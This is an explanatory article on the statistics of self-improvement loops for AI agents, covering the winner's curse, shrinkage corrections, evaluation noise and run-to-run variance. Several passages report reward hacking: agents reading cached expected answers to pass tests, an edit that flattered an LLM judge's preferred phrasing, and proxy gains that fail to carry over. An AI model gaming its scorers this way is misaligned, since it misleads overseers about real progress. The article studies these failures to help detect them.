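# Statistical pitfalls in claiming that an AI system has improved itself

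## What does a self-improvement loop measure?

In a self-improvement loop, a program proposes a change to an AI system, scores the changed system on a set of tasks, keeps the change if the score is good enough, and starts again from the result. The system is usually an agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Often the agent itself writes the changes. After dozens of rounds, the developers report how far the score has risen. For example, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coding agent edited its own code for 80 rounds and went from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. SWE-bench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and its tasks are repairs to real software.

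A self-improvement loop searches many versions of a system for ones that score well. The score measures ability imperfectly, so part of the rise in score may be due to chance. Going through a single round step by step helps show how much of the rise is real.

### One round of the loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides the loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that writes changes, and a gate that decides whether to accept them. The incumbent is the version the loop currently keeps, and a candidate is a changed version awaiting the gate's decision.

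Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The loop first diagnoses the habit from the agent's records, and the proposer then drafts an instruction to run the tests before submitting. Suppose the current agent (the incumbent) solves 100 of 200 tasks, and the agent with the new instruction (the candidate) solves 104. These 200 tasks are the selection set, because their scores decide which changes are kept. Under greedy acceptance, the simplest rule, the loop commits any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, so this candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round.

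Real loops vary this pattern. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that proposes several candidates per round and promotes at most one. In the automated machine-learning research that *Rehearse* (2026) describes, scoring a candidate means running a full training job. Zhang and colleagues' loop keeps an archive of old versions and can branch from any of them, though it is more likely to branch from those with better scores.

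Self-improvement loops also differ in what they edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the weights of the underlying model and the harness around it, which the paper calls the "scaffold". The harness consists of instructions, memory, tools and the control code that connects them. Changes to the weights are slow and expensive and affect the model's behaviour everywhere. Changes to the harness are quicker to make and easier to undo, and the Darwin Gödel Machine makes only these. Which part changes matters little for the statistics, because a greedy gate compares two scores in the same way whether the difference comes from a new sentence in a prompt or a week of training.

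### True performance and the score

Nobody builds a coding agent to solve the same 200 tasks forever. The quantity of interest is how well it would do on tasks of that kind in general. Gao and colleagues define it as an expectation:

J(A) = E[u(X, S)]

Here A is the system, X is a task drawn at random from the population of tasks, S is A's output on that task, and u is the output's mark, between 0 and 1. The average runs over both tasks and the system's own randomness, since a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. J(A) is the system's true performance, which no one can observe directly. A benchmark score estimates it from n tasks.

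The size of the error is easy to work out when each task is simply passed or failed. If a system passes a random task with probability p, one result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true performance:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 tasks and a true pass rate of 50%, this gives a standard error of √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured 50% is compatible with anything from 43% to 57%. The candidate's 2-point lead over the incumbent in the example is smaller than one standard error. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and a standard error of 1 point at a 50% pass rate takes 2,500. A screening on 10 tasks has a standard error of 16 points.

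Scores have sampling error even when every version of a system is tested on the same fixed list of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard justification, which is to treat the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, so that the score is evidence about skill rather than about the list. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second is not reliably better, because either count could easily change by 5 with another 100 questions.

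The error has two sources, the choice of tasks and the variability of the answers, and their variances add. Miller considers a case in which task difficulty is spread evenly, so that the system's chance of success ranges from 0 on the hardest tasks to 1 on the easiest. The choice of tasks then contributes a variance of 1/12 and the variability of the answers 1/6, which together make the 1/4 in the calculation above. Running each of the 200 tasks many times would average out the variability of the answers, but the standard error would fall only from 3.5 points to 2.0, because the error from the choice of tasks would remain. Wang allows an exception when someone cares only about the listed tasks, as with a driving test whose questions are public. The choice of tasks is then no longer a source of error.

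The formula can understate the uncertainty because it assumes that tasks are independent, and tasks are often related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Coding tasks from the same repository could plausibly have the same problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against intervals based on the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, so 200 tasks may be too few.

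A bigger problem is that the formula describes the score of a version picked before anyone saw the results, whereas a self-improvement loop picks versions because of their results. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse. A version's inflation is the gap between its score on the selection set and its accuracy on held-out tasks, which played no part in proposing or choosing changes. Sometimes the loop makes a false commit, accepting a change that does not improve true performance, and every later round builds on it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of a search in this way.

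### Three claims in one rising curve

"The system improved itself" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

The most modest claim, a version claim, is that the final version is better than the one the loop started from. A firm that only wants to deploy the final agent needs to establish only this claim. It compares two fixed systems, and the quantity to estimate is J(final) − J(start). The estimate is uncertain because the tasks are sampled and the systems' answers can vary, so testing on more held-out tasks is enough to resolve it. This requires only one run of the loop, meaning one complete execution from the starting system.

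A procedure claim is a claim that the loop produces better versions on average. Gao and colleagues write this as the expected value of J(final) − J(start), taken over everything that could have gone differently in the run. A lucky proposal in round 3 changes the proposer's input in round 4, and two runs from the same start can end far apart, so the unit of evidence is the run. Suppose five runs produce true gains of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points. The mean is 5, with a standard error of 1.4 and a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. Measuring each final version on a million tasks would not narrow that interval, because the true gains differ from run to run. A team that had done only one of these runs might have reported a gain of 1 point or 9 points.

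Machine-learning researchers encountered this problem before agents existed. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) points out that training a neural network from different random seeds produces different models. One model from method A can be significantly better than one model from method B and still worse than B's other models, so a significance test on those two models doesn't show which method is better.

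The most ambitious claim, an improver claim, is that the system has become better at improving itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask that comparisons start the original and revised improvers from the same learner, with matched budgets and independent tests of what each produces. They treat as a separate question whether the system has changed its own improvement procedure and kept using it. Inspecting what the system edited and reused can answer that question, but whether the change helped has to be measured, and each improver's average gain is an average over runs. To claim that a loop *tends* to produce better improvers, one would need several improvers from separate runs of the loop, and several runs of each improver.

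| Claim | What it asserts | What is sampled | What sharpens the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The final version beats the starting one | Tasks, and answers to them | More held-out tasks |
| Procedure | The loop yields better versions on average | Runs | More complete runs |
| Improver | The revised system improves systems better than the original did | Improvers, and runs of each | More improvers, with several runs each |

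Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI present evidence at all three levels, but it weakens quickly from one level to the next. Their loop rewrites the harness of an agent that does machine-learning research. Over eight days it produced 99 proposals and accepted seven, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. For the version claim, they tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the search, and it beat the starting agent on all four. For the procedure claim, they completed two more runs, which accepted two and four rewrites. For the improver claim, they put an agent from the middle of the main run in charge of the loop and compared it with a human-engineered agent in the same role. Each drove three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average grades ended at 0.780 and 0.782. The team calls the result inconclusive, which seems right given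 that they tested only one improver and did three runs per side.

People conflate these claims partly because a plausible assumption connects them. Zhang and colleagues argue that rewriting one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at rewriting itself, and they call this a key assumption. It may well be true, but a benchmark score does not test it, even if the score keeps rising. When the incumbent is by definition the best-graded version so far, its recorded grade cannot fall, however poor the improver. More attempts also raise the chance of finding a strong candidate, as Pu and colleagues note, so extra computation can make an unchanged proposer look like a better one. The gain in the final product may then be real but wrongly attributed to a better proposer. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise hold that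 repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement.

### Luck and faulty scorers

A score can also mislead because the scorer is wrong. It helps to write the score as a sum:

score = true performance + scorer error + sampling error

"True performance" here means the score a perfect scorer would give. Sampling error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but there is no reason to expect scorer error to shrink. Suppose an agent finds a trick that lets it pass 6% of all tasks without solving them. On 200 tasks, the trick adds about 6 points to the score. On 20,000 tasks, it still adds 6 points, even though the standard error falls to about a third of a point.

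*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports both fooled scorers and too small a sample in a single set of loops. In early runs, agents with access to the file system read the expected answers from cached results of earlier evaluations. The developers noticed because those runs passed a test case that no agent could pass without cheating. In another case, an edit raised the score by imitating phrasing that the judge, a language model, favored, while the agent's precision at finding defects did not change. In a third, an adjustment tuned on a subset of examples looked much better there than it did in general because the subset was too small.

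Exploiting a scorer is usually called reward hacking, and it can be common. An earlier study appended to *SpecBench* (2026) had agents optimise code against a proxy measure, then checked the results under more realistic conditions. In 73.8% of optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the proxy measure improved but performance on the real task did not. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This definition of reward hacking includes every gain that fails to carry over, so some of the cases are probably due to luck. Longer searches do not always raise the rate. In a similar test on 38 cases, Srikanth and colleagues saw it fall from 55% for their starting agent to 32% for the final one. By the formula above, each of those percentages has a standard error of about 8 points, so the fall is suggestive but its size is very uncertain.

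Changing one thing at a time helps to tell chance inflation from exploitation. Fresh tasks with the same scorer expose chance inflation, but a trick that works on any task will also work on the fresh ones, so finding it takes a different scorer or a person reading the transcripts. Developers can counter exploitation by isolating the agent from the answers and auditing the marking. Chance inflation is the statistical problem, and it can occur even when the agent doesn't cheat and the scorer has no faults. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) observes that a large enough search over a fixed set of tasks can find versions that score higher on those tasks but do no better, or even worse, on others. Sun and colleagues trace false commits to three features of the loop: it picks the best of several candidates within a round, it repeats the test over many rounds, and it shapes later candidates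 in response to earlier results on the same tasks. Using fresh tasks in every round would fix only the third.

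## Why does keeping the best score overstate the gain?

Suppose a loop proposes four changes to a coding agent, and none of them has any effect. All four candidates have the same true pass rate as the incumbent, but chance pushes each score a little too high or too low. The loop keeps the candidate with the highest score, which is the one with the luckiest error. The winning score is too low only if all four scores are too low, which happens about once in 16 rounds.

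How far the best score overshoots depends on the number of candidates. If the K errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then on average

inflation of the best version = κ(K) × SE

where SE is the standard error of a single score, and κ(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. With 200 tasks and a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the best of 80 equally good versions looks about 8.6 points too good. The loop's log would show a rise from 50% to nearly 59%, and none of it would be real.

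The factor κ grows slowly with the number of versions. For 1,000 equal versions it is 3.24, which makes the gain expected from luck only about 3 points larger than for 80. This kind of luck therefore probably can't explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise over 80 rounds.

### Testing every version on the same tasks

The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, as if each version had its own 200 tasks. But a loop usually tests every version on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores go up, including the starting version's. This shared error doesn't help one candidate beat another, and it largely cancels out of the measured gain over the starting version.

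The winner's curse comes from the part of the error that differs between versions. The size of that part depends on the discordant tasks, which one version solves and the other fails. If two equally good versions disagree on a fraction q of tasks, the difference between their scores on a random task is +1, −1 or 0, with variance q. Each version contributes half of that variance, so over n tasks the part of its error not shared with the other has a standard deviation of √(q/(2n)).

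Two unrelated versions with 50% pass rates disagree on half the tasks, so each version's own error is the same 3.5 points as before. If the versions disagree on only 20% of tasks, that error shrinks to 2.2 points, and the best of 80 leads by 5.4 points through luck instead of 8.6. At 5% disagreement, the lucky lead is 2.7 points. Small prompt edits therefore inflate the best score by fewer points, but their true effects are probably smaller too, so luck may still make up most of the apparent gain.

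### When some versions really are better

Now suppose that the 16 candidates' true pass rates differ, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The variances add to 2² + 3.5² = 16.25, so the scores have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The highest score will be about 1.77 × 4.0 = 7.1 points above the average.

Only 4 of those 16.25 units of variance come from real differences. A high score can come from a good version or a lucky error, and on average the winner's lead divides between the two in proportion to their variances:

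shrinkage factor = true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 4 / 16.25 ≈ 0.25

The winner's true lead over the average candidate is thus about 1.8 points. If someone tested all 16 again on fresh tasks, the winner's lead would on average fall from 7.1 points to 1.8, even though nothing about it had changed. This is regression to the mean. The same calculation gives the following results for other searches:

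| Candidates | Tasks per candidate | Winner's measured lead (points) | Winner's true lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 200 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 200 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 800 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Going from 16 candidates to 80 adds 2.7 points to the measured lead but only 0.7 to the true one. Using four times as many tasks lowers the measured lead and raises the true one, because the loop selects good candidates more reliably. Testing 16 candidates on 800 tasks finds a better version than testing 80 on 200, and takes fewer evaluations (12,800 against 16,000). So if two teams use the same proposer, the team that made the larger true gain may well report the smaller one.

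If all the scores are equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best choice after shrinkage, and only the claim about how good it is needs correcting. But if some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the ranking. With the same true spread, a 20-point lead on 10 tasks, where the error is 16 points, shrinks to about 0.3 points, while a 5-point lead on 200 tasks shrinks to about 1.2.

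### From the best candidate to an accepted change

A loop cares about the gain over its incumbent, and the incumbent's score is noisy too. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, build a model of one round that takes this into account. For each of K candidates,

measured gain = true gain + c + η

True gains vary around a mean μ with standard deviation s. The term η is the candidate's own error, and c is an error that all candidates share because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent happened to fail several tasks it usually solves, every candidate looks better than it is. Hu and Tang assume that these quantities are independent and normal, and that the tasks are fresh.

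Their first proposition is the shrinkage rule applied within a round. The candidate with the highest measured gain has an expected true lead over the round's average of h times its measured lead, where h = s²/(s² + e²) and e is the standard deviation of η. On average, its measured gain over the incumbent exceeds its true gain by

expected overstatement = (1 − h) × κ(K) × √(s² + e²)

The overstatement is the gain measured on the selection set minus the gain on held-out tasks. The shared error c does not appear in this formula because it averages zero on fresh tasks and cannot affect which candidate scores highest.

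The overstatement also doesn't depend on the mean μ, so it is just as large when the proposals are bad. If the average proposal lowers the pass rate by 5 points, the winner of the 16 candidates from before will, on average, measure 2.1 points better than the incumbent (7.1 − 5) but have a true pass rate 3.2 points lower.

The formula covers the best candidate in every round, whether or not the loop accepts it. A greedy loop accepts it only if its measured gain is positive, which adds more bias. Hu and Tang give the example of a single candidate whose true effect is −1 standard error. With no other candidates to choose from, the average error over all rounds is zero. But the loop accepts the change only when random error more than offsets the harm, which happens 16% of the time, and the average error in those cases is 1.53 standard errors. If the standard error is 3.5 points, an accepted change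 that lowers the true score by 3.5 points would be logged, on average, as a gain of about 1.8 points.

The filter adds less bias when proposals are good, because helpful changes mostly pass due to their real effect, while harmful ones can pass only through luck. The average error after acceptance is 0.80 standard errors for a change with no effect and 0.29 for a change that helps by one standard error.

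Proposing several harmful candidates at once makes false commits more common. If four candidates are each worse than the incumbent by one standard error and their errors are independent, at least one will look better than the incumbent in 50% of rounds (1 − 0.84⁴). If half of the error variance comes from the shared incumbent, the figure falls to about 37%. Hu and Tang show that a loop in this situation gets steadily worse on average, by the harm per change times the chance of acceptance, even though its log records every commit as a gain.

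### Checking the model on held-out tasks

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often proposals help. Ordinary loops don't reveal this because they record only noisy scores. Hu and Tang therefore ran loops in which they also tested every candidate, accepted or not, on 600 held-out tasks. Qwen language models, most with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, rewrote their own instructions for three jobs: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each round, the proposer received the current instruction and four failures, and wrote four rewrites.

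The loops started from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first round's rewrites improved on it. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat their incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A larger proposer with 14 billion parameters did little better, with 9 to 20% of its later rewrites helping. These shares are approximate, since even with 600 tasks each effect has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

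These models are all small by current standards, and a stronger model working on code might succeed more often. But Srikanth and colleagues' much more capable research agent had only seven of its 99 proposals accepted, so a low success rate doesn't seem limited to small models.

To test the shrinkage rule, Hu and Tang split the 600 tasks in two. They picked each round's best candidate on the first part and measured how much of its lead over the other candidates remained on the second. They repeated this with 200 random splits in nine settings, using 8 to 256 tasks for selection. The fraction of the lead that remained differed from the model's prediction by 0.034 on average when the model used the actual distribution of effects, and by 0.064 when it assumed a normal distribution. The normal version overestimated this fraction in settings where a few rewrites were disastrous. These results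 are good evidence for the form of the rule, but the predictions took the spread of true effects from the same runs, and they would be less accurate in a loop where the spread has to be guessed.

With 16 selection tasks, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead survived. The formula explains the wide range. Rewrites within a round typically differed in true accuracy by about 7 points on TREC, but by only 0.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model on Banking77. Judging by the disagreement rates that Hu and Tang report, the error in each candidate's score on 16 tasks was between about 3 and 9 points. With an error of 7 points, a spread of 7 gives a shrinkage factor of one half. A spread of 0.6 gives a factor of only about 4% even with an error of 3 points, so in that case the loop was choosing almost at random.

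Hu and Tang also looked for the extra bias from acceptance in 72 first-round commits from separate greedy loops. For 21 of these commits, which used 16 selection tasks, the measured gains exceeded the held-out gains by 9.1 points on average. The model predicted 9.0 when it allowed for acceptance and 6.0 when it did not. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncertainty was about 4 points either way and the model was far off in individual settings (on Banking77, it predicted 7.0 points but the observed value was 12.9). With 256 tasks, the average overstatement was only 0.1 points. From the second round on, the loops reused the same tasks, and the model's assumptions no longer held.

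### Older versions of the problem and their corrections

Animal breeders have used the shrinkage rule for decades. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest bulls and heaviest cows, the offspring's average advantage in weight is only a fraction of the parents' average advantage. That fraction is the heritable share of the variance. Hu and Tang note that their proposition reduces to this "breeder's equation" when there is no shared error.

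Decision researchers encountered the same effect in business plans. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* traces the term "postdecision surprise" to Harrison and March (1984). The surprise is what an option delivers minus what the analysis predicted, and it tends to be negative for the option that looked best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are equally good, the expected disappointment from choosing the one with the highest estimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error.

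The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in the original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, and the decision maker still overestimates the chosen option's value on average, even though they pick the best option 92% of the time.

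Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction. The analyst states in advance how the true values are likely to be distributed (the prior), combines this with the known accuracy of the estimates, and ranks the options by the result. With normal distributions, this means shrinking each estimate towards the prior mean. The correction depends on the prior and the assumed error being accurate. For Hu and Tang's smallest model on TREC, a pilot study estimated the average effect of a rewrite at +5.6 points in the first round and −9.4 points afterwards, with spreads of 8.6 and 7.1. Suppose a rewrite measures 5 points better, with an error of 5 points. The best estimate of its true gain is 5.2 points under the first-round prior but 0.2 under the later one, so a developer who kept using the first-round prior in later rounds would overestimate the gain.

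Technology companies have the same problem with A/B tests, in which they show a change to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. Companies tend to launch the changes that test significantly positive. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, estimate the resulting bias in the total effect of the launched features. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that do nothing, and launches any that measure more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. On average it will launch two or three, each with a measured effect of about 2.3 standard errors, and the total will be nearly 6 standard errors, all due to chance. Correcting such a total requires knowing the launch threshold and the size of the errors. Records of the failed tests also help, since any of them could have passed by chance, but a self-improvement loop that logs only its accepted changes doesn't keep them.

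*Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, applies the Bayesian correction to launched features. If the prior is right, the corrected total is unbiased even though the company launched only the features that passed. Companies that run many experiments can estimate the prior from their results. *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, a blog post about similar work at Airbnb, recommends a model that does this.

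A self-improvement loop can similarly compare the spread of scores within each round with the spread that noise alone would produce, and treat the excess as real. When Hu and Tang tried this with 16 selection tasks, the shrunken leads came within 0.6 points of the held-out leads on average, compared with 5.0 points before shrinkage. The estimate was imprecise in any single run. The method also corrects only a candidate's lead over the others in its round, so it can't show whether all of them are worse than the incumbent.

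*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) uses a method that doesn't need a prior. One of its examples is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. Participants at the San Jose site earned over $6,500 more than the control group over two years, while effects at the other sites were small. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites and found no benefit. In simulations based on the trial, the estimate for the best site was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000.

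Their correction uses the fact that the winner's estimate must exceed the runner-up's. Given that a site won, its estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The method finds the true effect that would make the observed estimate the median of this truncated distribution. When the winner is far ahead, the cut-off hardly matters and the correction is tiny. San Jose was far enough ahead that the correction moved its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that luck in selection cannot explain the failed replication. A disappointing follow-up therefore does not prove a winner's curse, because the programme may have worked less well elsewhere.

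When the runner-up is close behind, many true effects are compatible with the result, and the conditional confidence interval can become extremely wide. Candidates in a self-improvement loop are often close because they are small edits of the same system. To limit the width, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method that also uses an interval wide enough to cover all the options at once. They tested both methods on data about which American neighbourhoods give poor children the best prospects. By the usual estimate, children in the top-ranked areas end up 12.3 percentile points higher in the income distribution than children in the areas where families with housing vouchers typically lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.3 points, with intervals averaging 3.6 points wide, and the purely conditional estimate was 8.2 points, with intervals averaging 21.5 points wide. In simulations, Bayesian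 intervals with a normal prior estimated from the same data contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in some regions, partly because the true effects did not follow a normal distribution.

A simpler method is to split the data, using one part to choose the winner and the other to measure it. This removes the bias without requiring a prior, but it leaves less data for the choice. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing with half the data lowered the true effect of the selected site by $514, or about a quarter.

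The hybrid and conditional methods assume approximately normal estimates with known errors, which is doubtful when the score comes from 16 tasks and can take only 17 values. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, relax the requirements on the data by adding randomisation, and they mention top-ranked models on leaderboards as one use. These methods suit a single choice from a given list, but in a self-improvement loop the winner of one round becomes the incumbent for the next, and the proposer writes the next list after seeing the results.

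## How much do scores change when the system has not?

The winner's curse grows with the noise in each score, so estimating the curse requires knowing how noisy the scores are. The standard error of an accuracy accounts for the choice of tasks and the randomness of the answers. It does not account for variation caused by the servers that run an agent or by random events inside a self-improvement loop. Researchers can measure much of this noise by retesting an unchanged system.

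### Noise in a single evaluation

Repeating a test on the same tasks measures the noise in the model's output, but not the error from the choice of tasks, which only more tasks reduce. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, and in a long task one different token early on can lead the agent to a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and ran each combination ten times. The standard deviation of a single score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across the combinations, with a median of 1.5.

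The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points. A standard deviation of 1.5 points already implies an average gap of 4.6, because the highest and lowest of ten random draws are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The noise is no larger than simple theory predicts. If task difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the variability of the answers alone gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points on 500 tasks.

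The noise comes from tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times through 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancelled. Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-report task in one attempt and 0.10 in another. Using more tasks and more attempts per task reduces this noise.

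Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always choose the most likely token, but scores in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests varied at least as much as at higher temperatures. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the grouping can change how the hardware rounds its sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding decides which one the model chooses. In one example, two attempts to fix the same bug were identical for 93 tokens. Then one agent searched a single file and the other searched the whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

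In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of batching by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 200 maths problems twice at temperature 0. With 64 requests in progress at once, 8% of the verdicts changed between the two passes, compared with 2% when they sent one request at a time. The remaining changes may come from other customers' requests on the same server. Like sampling noise, all of these changes average out over more tasks or attempts.

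### Servers, limits and broken tasks

Agents run programs and install software, so their scores also depend on the machines they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processing power. Under the strictest setting, the test infrastructure stopped any task that exceeded its allowance, even briefly, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% failed this way, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

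Only part of that rise came from fewer crashes. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory let the agent use memory-intensive methods that the limits had ruled out. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that two harnesses for GPT-5.4 differed by 20 points on Terminal-Bench under the standard time limit, and that a longer limit closed the gap. A self-improvement loop could therefore raise its score by making the agent faster, without enabling it to solve any task it couldn't already solve with more time. Speed may be useful, but it isn't the improvement a reader would assume. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found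 that removing the time and memory limits raised Terminal-Bench scores by 5 to 10 points, and noted that slow responses from the model's server use up the agent's time.

Running more tasks and attempts averages out random crashes, but it doesn't help with a limit or a slow server that affects every attempt. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though they did not measure this formally. If a loop scores the incumbent in the morning and the candidate in the evening, when the servers are busier, the effect of server load could be mistaken for a difference between the agents. Testing both versions side by side on the same hardware avoids this, and repeating the test on several days helps.

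Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and repairing them raised some agents' scores by more than 10 points. Repeated testing would not have exposed these defects, because they caused scorer error rather than noise. The maintainers have since changed the tasks and the time limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time.

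### Noise inside the loop

The outcome of training also depends on the random seed. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions, keeping those that agreed with its most common answer among eight attempts. They ran the training with three seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model gained 20 problems and lost 11, which a team using only that seed would have reported as an improvement. With the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third it gained 18 and lost 24. They estimated each success rate from 128 attempts, so sampling noise cannot explain much of the difference between seeds.

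The order of tasks matters when an agent learns as it goes. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write notes after each task and consult them in later ones. It used two published methods: Agent Workflow Memory, which records the steps of successful attempts, and ReasoningBank, which draws lessons from successes and failures. The main experiments used GPT-5-mini on three benchmarks of web tasks, with three complete runs of each setting.

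ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8% to 56.3% on WebArena's 812 tasks in their usual order. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks into two random orders, the rate fell to 49.8% and 50.7%, about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Changing the order therefore lowered the rate by about 6 points, four times the original gain. The usual order runs from easy to hard in parts of the benchmark, which probably helps the agent learn sounder lessons early on. But on a second benchmark, VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better than the agent without memory in all three orders.

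Even the 1.5-point gain in the usual order is uncertain. A difference that large between two sets of three runs would often arise by chance (p = 0.23). With six runs each, the gain was 1.4 points, and the evidence for it was stronger but still inconclusive (p = 0.07).

Ye and colleagues also argue that memory makes scores vary more between runs. On 180 tasks on the software site GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 of their 24 main comparisons. But a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, and when they tried two other models on WebArena, it rose in only 12 of 24 comparisons, as one would expect by chance. Memory may therefore increase the variation only for some models, although results varied a lot between runs for all of them.

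The agents' notes show how an early accident can affect later behavior. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated driving distances with a formula for straight-line distance on a globe. This sometimes produced a correct answer, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier in a run it saved the lesson, the more often it used the method afterwards. Agents also saved advice to use programming interfaces, although they could only use a browser.

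Ye and colleagues tried to prevent bad lessons by also giving the note-writing model the marking criteria, error messages from the browser, and a list of methods to avoid. This recovered 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, which they calculated as 31% of the loss. The agent still did worse than it would have without any memory.

### What more testing can reduce

The sources of noise respond to different remedies:

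| Source of noise | More tasks | More attempts per task | More complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Reduce it | No effect | No effect if all runs share the test |
| Sampling of the output | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Batching on the server | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Random infrastructure failures | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Limits or slow servers that affect every attempt | No effect | No effect | Help only if conditions vary |
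| Training seeds and other choices in the loop | No effect | No effect | Reduce it, with a new seed each time |
| Order of tasks | No effect | No effect | Reduce it, with a new order each time |

A simple formula shows how much each remedy helps. Suppose a team completes R runs of a loop and tests each final version on the same n tasks, with m attempts at each task. If the sources of noise are independent, the variance of the average score is roughly

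V(run)/R + V(task)/n + V(attempt)/(R × n × m)

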